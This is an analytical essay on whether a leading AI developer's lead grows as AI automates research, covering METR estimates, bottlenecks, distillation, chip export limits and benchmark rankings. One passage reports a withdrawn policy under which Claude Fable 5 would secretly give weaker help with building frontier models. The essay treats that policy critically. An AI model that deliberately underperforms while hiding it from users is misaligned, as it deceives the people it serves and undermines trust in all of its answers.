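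The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If Anthropic is really improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate and its nearest rival at 1.4 times, Anthropic's lead would grow each year by half a year of progress at the earlier rate, which the rival would need a little over four months to cover.

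METR offered two more mundane explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's November figures, reports a milder change in the company's own tracking. It says leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the same index. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024.

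METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the argument that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

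Faster AI progress can also be explained without automated research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several developers have such models, so this part of the acceleration doesn't lengthen any one developer's lead.

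Employees' impressions add little evidence about how much AI speeds up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. If that were true of the research as a whole, it would be strange for progress to have only doubled. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

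### Whether bottlenecks stop the leader or everyone

AI can make work done at a computer twelve times faster while only doubling the overall pace of research, because research also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up. How such an obstacle affects the leader's advantage depends heavily on whether each developer meets it on reaching a certain level of capability or all of them meet it on the same date.

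Suppose both developers gain 10 points a month and the follower is 20 points, or two months, behind. Beyond 100 points, research becomes twice as hard. The leader reaches 100 first and slows to 5 points a month, while the follower continues at 10. When the follower reaches 100, the leader is at 110. The gap has halved to 10 points, but the lag is still two months.

Suppose that a chip shortage halves everyone's pace on the day the leader reaches 100. The follower, at 80, slows to 5 points a month and needs four months to reach 100, by which time the leader is at 120. The gap is still 20 points, but the lag has doubled from two months to four. A general slowdown therefore lengthens a lead in time, which is the reverse of Kokotajlo's correction that a general speed-up shortens it.

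Developers need compute to test ideas as well as to train models, and Chan, Winter and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much this limits progress. Better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion if small experiments predict results at large scale, but not if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A developer with less compute reaches this limit earlier and at a lower level of capability, so the limit slows the follower more than the leader and lengthens the follower's lag.

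Long training runs slow the leader and its followers more equally. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more, and that even a company with a million AI researchers has to wait for it to finish. As long as that holds, a leader three months ahead is about one generation ahead, because it can't train five generations in that time. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though nobody knows how much progress this allows.

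The slowest remaining step is often waiting for a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, a ten-hour session would contain two hours of work and eight of waiting. A model that worked ten times faster would shorten the session only to 8.2 hours, while removing the waiting would shorten it to two. People can supervise several sessions at once, so research as a whole loses less time to waiting than a single session does. But Amdahl's law still applies, which means that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

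Human review limits the leader and the follower equally only if both require the same amount. If the follower reviews less, it could gain more from doing so than the leader gains from having a better model. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push developers towards handing the remaining human tasks to AI, partly because developers expect an early lead to compound.

OpenAI said in September that tasks that resist automation could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that compute could matter more as other obstacles shrink (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead for Anthropic in the next twelve months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards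 Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Revenue and compute

Better models bring in money, which buys the compute for the next ones. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Willison (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion by July 2026, up from $47 billion in May, and that OpenAI's was over $40 billion by late August.

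If Anthropic and OpenAI spent the same fraction of revenue on compute, Anthropic could buy about 60% more. But higher revenue did not keep OpenAI ahead earlier. Anthropic was the smaller company for most of this period and still overtook it in revenue, so customers can quickly shift their spending to whichever company has the more useful product. The article that Willison cites also reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well.

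Revenue lengthens the follower's lag if the follower earns less at a given level of capability than the leader did at that level. Having more revenue at the moment is not enough, because the follower will earn more too once it has a better model. The follower seems likely to earn less at each level, because the first company to sell a capability can charge a high price for it, and the second has to compete with the first. Scarce chips add to the effect, since every chip the leader buys is one that the follower can't have. But the follower can buy its chips later, when they are better, and investors will often pay for a promising follower's compute long before it has the revenue.

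AI also improves the finances of the company that makes it. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI credited one of its models with helping to cut the cost of serving users by 20%. This saving leaves more compute for research. A follower can make the same saving when it has an equally good model, so such savings widen the gap without changing the lag.

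At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000. Many small laboratories already cannot afford that much, and only a company with its own models and data centres can get it for less than the list price.

### Researchers and users

Talented people prefer to work where the best models and the most compute are. When a researcher leaves the runner-up for the leader, the runner-up slows down and the leader speeds up, which lengthens the calendar lag. The effect could be large while people still supply the main ideas, but it could also fade. In OpenAI's survey, the median employee would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents would not have lost their own jobs, but the result suggests that a developer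 short of staff might manage if it had enough compute. People who leave the leader also take what they know with them.

The case that user data widens a lead is weaker than it looks. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and their daily use was about 50% higher six months after they joined than in the first month. This shows that people find more uses for the product, but not that their conversations make the next model better. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding came largely from models making their own attempts and learning from automatic checks, which requires no users. Users probably matter more where a computer can't check the answer, as in giving advice or running a business. In those areas, a leader with more users would learn faster than a follower at the same level, and the calendar lag between them would grow, though nobody has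 published a measurement of how much.

### Keeping the best model inside the company

A developer that keeps a finished model unreleased can use it to do research that rivals can't match with anything on the market. Anthropic did this in 2026. The three strongest models in METR's assessment were unreleased, and they finished training at different times between July and October. According to thezvi, including the internal models raised the estimated speed of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate.

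Keeping the best model internal lengthens the real lag, because followers can't rent the model, study its answers or train their own models on them. It also leads anyone who estimates the lag from release dates to underestimate it. If the leader's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and the follower releases each model as soon as it is ready, the true lag is four months longer than the dates suggest.

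Anthropic also withheld the explanation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that saying what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is about safety, but it has the same effect on followers as the first. Anthropic was still more open than the leading companies Kokotajlo imagined "going quiet", since it let outsiders in and allowed them to publish their main conclusion.

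A developer that keeps its technology to itself loses sales. Christiano thought these losses would be ruinous, because a company that does not trade can't afford what it needs. Automated research weakens this objection somewhat. For a few months, a model that speeds up the company's own work may be worth more for research than as a product, and the company can keep selling the previous model in the meantime.

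### Rules that burden rivals

A leading developer could also press for regulation that burdens its rivals more than itself. A fixed cost of $100 million a year for audits and paperwork is about 0.15% of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion, and 10% for one that earns $1 billion. Such a rule would slow small developers at every level of capability and so lengthen their lag. It would barely affect a runner-up of similar size to the leader, the developer most likely to catch up.

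Rules that apply to the most capable models reduce the leader's advantage, because the leader has to comply first. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. If every developer kept to a slowdown, the leader would stay ahead but lose the chance to widen its lead. A rule's effect on the lag between developers depends on its details, and its supporters' motives don't reliably predict that effect.

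### When the firm ahead invests more

A leader still has to use its advantages, and a comfortable leader might relax while a desperate follower works harder. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the conditions under which being ahead leads a firm to invest more than the firm behind, which widens its lead further. They call this increasing dominance.

Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler gave a general account in 2001, and a simple case shows how it works. Two firms make the same product, and when they sell Q units in total the price is 100 − Q. The leader's cost is 39 per unit and the follower's is 41. Each chooses how much to sell, given what the other sells. The standard result is that

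sales = (100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) / 3

and that profit equals sales squared. Before any investment, the leader would sell 21 units and the follower 19.

Each firm can first pay to reduce its cost per unit. A reduction of y costs 2y², so each further step is more expensive than the last. The firm stops where the next step costs as much as it brings in. At the margin, a further unit of reduction costs 4y and raises profit by 4/3 of the number of units the firm sells, so the best reduction is a third of that number. A cheaper process saves money on every unit, so it is worth more to the firm that sells more units. The leader cuts its cost by 8 and then sells 24 units, and the follower cuts by 7 and sells 21.

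If the firms repeat this, each time considering only the next round's profit, the lead grows:

| Round | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Gap | Calendar lag, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39 | 41 | 2 | |
| 1 | 31 | 34 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 21.81 | 26.31 | 4.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 11.20 | 17.95 | 6.75 | 0.64 |

The lag grows along with the gap, assuming that costs fall steadily within each round. When the follower reaches a given cost, it faces a stronger rival than the leader did at that cost, so it sells less and has less reason to invest. An AI developer that reaches a capability second and has to sell it more cheaply likewise has less reason to invest.

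Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a related force in 1993, in a model where two firms continually compete to shift the gap between them and chance also moves it. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profit. In the example above, two firms with costs of 40 each would earn 800 together, while firms with costs of 36 and 44 would earn 832. Moving from 39 and 41 to 36 and 44 gains the leader 135 and loses the follower 105, so the leader has more reason to widen the gap than the follower has to prevent it. If two equal firms would earn more together than a strong one and a weak one, the same force helps the follower. Other forces in the model, such as the cost of effort, can also work against the leader.

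Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan studied firms that learn by selling, a case closer to the argument about user data. In their 1994 model, each sale lowers the seller's future costs until it has nothing more to learn. The leader is more likely to win the next customer if firms care very little or very much about the future, but may not be if they care a moderate amount. The leader's advantage is also temporary unless the follower leaves the market, because both firms eventually reach the end of the learning curve.

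Athey and Schmutzler's conditions are that the firm ahead gains more than its rival from the same improvement, and that investment by one firm makes investment less attractive to the other. Both conditions hold in the example and plausibly hold for companies that sell similar AI models. However, far-sighted firms can behave differently from the short-sighted ones in the table. For the leader's advantage to grow, its improvements also must not cost much more than the follower's. If the follower pays about 8.5% less than the leader for the same cost reduction, the leader's advantage stays at 2 in the first round instead of growing to 3. If the follower pays a quarter less, perhaps because it can copy what the leader had to discover, it overtakes the leader in that round.

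## What lets followers catch up

Trailing AI developers can spend less than the leader to make the same improvements, mainly because the leader has already found out what works. Economists call the spread of such knowledge "diffusion". The leader shares some of this knowledge on purpose, and could keep much of the rest from spreading only by giving up customers.

A leading developer can hide its methods more easily than the fact that something can be done. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model's scores rose as it used more computation on an answer. Davidson thought this alone made such models much easier to reproduce, because rivals then knew where to look. A published method helps rivals more, but the leading American companies now reveal little about theirs. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download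 and run them.

An open-weight release brings every other developer up to roughly the releasing developer's level. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot to generate early training data. American agencies accuse Moonshot of training on the answers of American models. If both claims are right, some of what Thinking Machines learned may have come from other American companies through Moonshot's model.

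Followers can hire the leader's employees, who know things that no paper or file contains, such as which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Kokotajlo expected this channel to narrow once AI does the research, because few people would then know the important details and a company can prevent leaks by its AIs more easily than leaks by its staff. Davidson agreed that spying would decline but thought that selling and publishing had always spread more knowledge.

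A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of the model's capabilities but not the knowledge of how to build it. Using the stolen model to serve many users or run many automated researchers still takes a lot of compute, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out.

Rivals can also learn from the leader's products. They can buy a robot or a chip and take it apart. They can't take apart a model that runs on its owner's servers, but they can ask it millions of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

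### How much distillation is worth

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a smaller model learned to match the probabilities that a larger one gave to each possible output. Companies don't show customers enough of these probabilities to do that, so rivals train on the model's text instead. They most want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it contains the method as well as the result.

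In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, analyzed the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million might together have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training, so the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably.

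Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial. It helps most with skills for which the follower has no training process, and some teacher models' answers unexpectedly make the student model worse. The best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and a follower can't buy those attempts from someone else.

In September, three American security agencies took the opposite view. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of data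 obtained this way.

The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is good evidence that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show how far behind they would be without it. Some of the dates are also wrong. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. In the Fox News article *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely.

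Klein also thought that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a rival can copy what the leader's model learned through practice. Lambert thought the opposite, because the rival has to do the practice itself. Both may be right about different parts of the process. The leader's transcripts can quickly bring a weak model up to a decent standard, but the follower has to do its own work to close the remaining gap.

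### Diffusion as a share of the gap

Gan's model gives diffusion this shape. The leader advances at speed v. The follower advances at speed a through its own research, and each month it also closes a fixed share d of the capability gap, G, by learning from the leader. The gap therefore changes each month by

v − a − dG.

A wider gap leaves more to copy, so diffusion speeds up as the leader pulls away and fades as the follower gets close. The gap stops changing when these forces balance, which happens at

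resting gap = (v − a) / d.

If the leader halts, v becomes zero and the gap shrinks at the speed a + dG. Adding up the time it takes to cover each small piece of the gap gives

catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the leader gains 1 point a month, while the follower gains 0.4 from its own research and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 0.6 / 0.1, or 6 points, which is 6 months at the leader's pace. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need 9.2 months to catch up.

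| Case | v | a | d | Resting gap (points) | Lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Both speeds doubled | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Only the leader ten times faster | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 96 | 9.6 | 32.2 |
| Diffusion halved | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 12 | 12 | 18.3 |
| Speeds and diffusion all ten times higher | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

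Doubling both speeds doubles the gap in points but leaves the lag at 6 months. Halving the diffusion rate doubles the lag. The lag is the resting gap divided by the leader's speed, which equals (1 − a/v) / d, where a is the follower's own speed, v is the leader's speed and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. This is always less than 1/d. At constant speeds, a follower that closes a tenth of the gap each month therefore never settles more than 10 months behind, however fast the leader is, though its catch-up time has no upper limit.

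If everyone's speed keeps rising, the lag is shorter still, because the gap never has time to reach its resting level. With both speeds doubling every six months and d fixed at 0.1, the lag in the example settles at about 3.4 months. This is Kokotajlo's correction with diffusion included.

In the model, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how much d rises when research speeds up. Suppose research becomes ten times faster for both developers. If copying hardly speeds up, as Kokotajlo expected, d stays near 0.1 and the lag settles at 6 months, but those 6 months contain ten times as much progress as before. If copying speeds up as much as invention, as Davidson expected, d rises tenfold and the lag falls to 0.6 months, about 18 days.

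The ceiling on the lag depends on the follower being able to absorb the same share of what it lacks however far behind it is, which may not hold when the gap is large. If the follower in the example could never copy more than half a point a month, it would advance by at most 0.9 points a month to the leader's 1 and keep falling further behind. Kokotajlo's picture of human engineers trying to understand a superintelligent competitor's products is an extreme case.

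Stealing weights closes the gap immediately, so it doesn't fit the formula either. If the thief's own research is no faster than before, the gap opens again, to 2.7 points after six months and 4.2 after a year. To stay level, the thief has to keep stealing weights, unless the stolen model can do research.

Gan used the model to infer how much of a real follower's progress might come from diffusion. Without diffusion, a follower that had been keeping pace with the leader would catch up in a time equal to its lag once the leader halted. The longer it takes beyond that, the more of its earlier progress must have come from the leader. A six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time imply that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. With the same catch-up time, the share is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

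Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rather than from measurements. In the full version of the model, these numbers imply that the follower's own research is worth only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, which looks doubtful. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips Chinese companies rent abroad roughly equal everything Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and these companies have more chips at home. A follower with that much compute would probably owe less than 80% of its progress to diffusion and catch a halted leader in less than twelve months.

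### Building the next model with the leader's latest one

In Gan's model, diffusion can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. The economist Parker Whitfill described how a follower could overtake the leader. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A rival then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and moves ahead without having had to pay to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. On this view, automated research gives the leader no lasting advantage, because the leader sells models that rivals can use to overtake it.

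The example leaves out what OpenAI does in the meantime, even though OpenAI also has GPT-8 and had it first. Renting the leader's model raises a, the speed of the follower's own research. If a rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the worked example, the lag falls from 6 months to 2. But the follower gets ahead only if a exceeds v, which requires faster progress than the leader makes with the same model. A company with much more compute could do this. The risk Whitfill describes is therefore greater for a leader with relatively little compute than for one that also has the most chips.

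The leader can slow followers by keeping its best model to itself. If OpenAI releases GPT-8 only when GPT-9 is finished, a rival starts work on its own GPT-9 just as OpenAI starts on GPT-10. The leader can also limit how much any customer can use, since automated research takes an enormous amount of computation. A rival that gave 1,000 researchers as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher used in October 2026 would spend about $600 million over 250 working days at list prices. OpenAI would almost certainly notice a customer that large, although the rival could split its purchases among many accounts.

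Hiding the model's reasoning is a weaker reply to Whitfill. It makes distillation harder, but a rival's engineers can still use the model to write their training code.

The leader can also forbid such work. Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown how a developer could do this, legally or technically. Anthropic, whose terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, tried in June 2026. According to Willison (2026), the company disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with building frontier models, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers protested, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Their objection seems hard to overcome, because a customer who knows that some answers are secretly worse has reason to doubt all of them.

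### What withholding costs

A leader that holds back its best model while selling the previous one loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. If the new model would raise the revenue of a company that earns $65 billion a year by a fifth, a four-month delay costs about $4.3 billion. A company of that size could afford this, but it would have less money to spend on compute.

Competition sets a tighter limit on how long a leader can withhold its best model. A leader that is six months ahead and withholds its best model for four months is only two months ahead in what it sells. If it waits seven months, its customers can get something better elsewhere. A company can therefore withhold its best model for a long time only if it is already far ahead of everyone who sells a similar product. Lambert thought price competition, partly from cheaper Chinese models, might lead some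 companies to offer their best models only inside their own products. But he thought selling access to outside developers was so basic to the business that no leading company would soon risk giving it up.

Withholding a model also protects the leader less if the runner-up keeps selling access to its own. Followers learn from the best model they can access, and the American agencies' list of distilled models includes versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If the leader withholds a model that is six months ahead of the best one on sale, followers can still get within six months of it by distilling those on sale.

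### Defences against distillation

In October 2026, Anthropic reported progress in blocking distillation while keeping Claude on the market. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data than before. That data was Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

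The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic stops reasoning data from moving between accounts, runs a two-stage filter to detect attempts to extract it, and bans or caps persistent abusers. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that legitimate customers can also be billed for requests the filter wrongly blocks, and that several developers had to change their software to suit the new restrictions. Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and it gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

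The result weakens but doesn't refute Lambert's prediction in February that nobody could fully restrict distillation. Anthropic still sells Claude's answers, which rivals can train on even without the reasoning. Developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, and there is no reason for a filter to block those people. Anthropic measured the reduction itself and doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. If a follower switches to distilling a less protected model, it loses only the difference between the two models, which is one reason the American agencies urged companies to share what they know about attackers.

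The effect of a 90% fall in stolen reasoning depends on how much of all diffusion that data accounts for. In the worked example, if it accounted for a tenth, the fall would lengthen the resting lag from 6 months to 6.6. If it accounted for half, the lag would grow to 10.9 months. Nobody has published an estimate of the share.

The effect also takes time to appear. Even if the defences had halved all diffusion, the lag in the example would have grown from 6 months to only about 6.6 after two months, and would take 14 months to get halfway to its new level of 12. Models released in late 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether the defences work, especially since their developers may have collected the training data before October.

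### Limits on rented chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted in May that renting them was legal even when the data centre was in the United States. Large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. President Biden's government had drafted limited restrictions, but the second Trump administration suspended them before they took effect.

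Rented chips helped to build some of China's best models. In an interview for Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk cited a White House statement that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, but a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites another think tank's estimate that rented chips could make up a quarter of all China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

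On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department closed much of this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Existing providers have ninety days to get one. For every tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops, ChinaTalk expects Chinese companies to reach a given amount of compute slightly more than a month later than they otherwise would, as of the end of 2028. A delay of six months, the figure in the title of ChinaTalk's article, would require the rule to stop a little under 60% of the rented compute.

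Cutting off Chinese companies' access to rented chips may be difficult. The rule exempts chips that a company uses only to recommend content, and the operator of the two largest data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The rule also does not yet cover companies that rent chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department is responsible for enforcing it, and the department's secretary already faces accusations of stalling a crackdown on smuggled chips. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Chinese companies are looking into renting in America and Europe through firms with no obvious ties to China, but people in the industry doubt that they can find large enough clusters that way.

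ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to be narrower than the compute gap, because followers can still learn from the leader. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more compute, since the seller's chips produce the training data. Chip limits therefore give followers a stronger reason to distil, so chip limits and limits on distillation each work better when the other is in place. If chip limits cut the follower's own research from 0.4 points a month to 0.3, the lag in the worked example rises from 6 months to 7. If diffusion is also halved, the same cut raises the lag from 12 months to 14.

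In Gan's full model, a follower takes twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving diffusion adds 2.9. Gan did not estimate what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it. A chip limit can become less effective if the follower learns to make its own chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, although China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times.

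Some effects may already be visible. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) has postponed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is struggling with the new barriers to distillation. It suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated in September. The nine-month figure can only be a forecast, because a lag grows by at most one month per month, even when the follower makes no progress. A developer that was six months behind in mid-September could therefore not have been nine months behind before mid-December.

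## What measured gaps between developers show, 2023 to 2026

If one developer were gradually pulling away, its models would stay ahead through several rounds of releases, and the second-best developer would take longer and longer to match them. A growing gap in scores would be weaker evidence, because it can also grow when the second developer follows the same path with a constant delay.

Most of the evidence comes from two indexes. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives more weight to more informative benchmarks. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The other is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Recent versions of that index each combine nine tests.

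### Changes at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

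These figures count models, and a company that replaces its own best model hasn't lost its lead. Grouping the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 by developer gives longer spells in front:

| In front from | Developer | Leading models | Scores | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 154.2, 155.9 | 70 |
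| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 157.7, 159.4 | 96 |

The last spell ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. OpenAI therefore led for 269 of these 306 days, or 88%. That is closer to the scenario than one would expect from 17 changes of leader.

But the longest leads on this index have become shorter. Each time OpenAI returned to first place, it passed the best score any rival had reached, so its lead over the second-best developer can't have been longer than its current spell in first place. The longest of these spells was 103 days. Earlier, Anthropic needed almost a year to match GPT-4, and OpenAI's first reasoning models kept the company in front for about half a year, from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

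Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on Epoch's index, and ProPakistani reports that this was Anthropic's first lead there in over a year. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Epoch estimates the recent trend at 14 points a year, so two points are about seven weeks of progress. By November, the top two models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Hong's team gave both models real tasks from its work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

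Artificial Analysis ranked the September models in the opposite order from Epoch. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra a score of 61, five points below Fable 5.1. The two indexes weigh different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* split Epoch's index by subject and found that Astra had set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

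On the Artificial Analysis index, 2026 looked somewhat more like the scenario, at least for a few months. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point in July, according to the scores in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and by five points in early September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place. Anthropic regained it in November, when Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum thinking setting, and that one setting lower the leading models tie at 62.

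A third test, GDPx, covers eleven fields from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite the model's weak results in software engineering. So at the end of 2026, which company is ahead depends on the test.

### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models trail by months instead of weeks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of about three and a half months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch measured how long open-weight models took to match each score on its index after a closed model first reached it. It treated two models as equal if their scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The lag varied widely and sometimes disappeared, as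 in mid-2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model available.

Epoch estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the leading model from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The estimate rose to six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older model to count as having caught up.

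The average gap of eight points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, which fits the longer figure better. If the rough conversion from the index's launch still holds, an eight-point gap also means the leading closed model could complete tasks about three times as long.

Epoch described the gap in May as slightly larger than in October. This is weak evidence of widening, because the two estimates use different rules and the second falls well within the first's uncertainty range.

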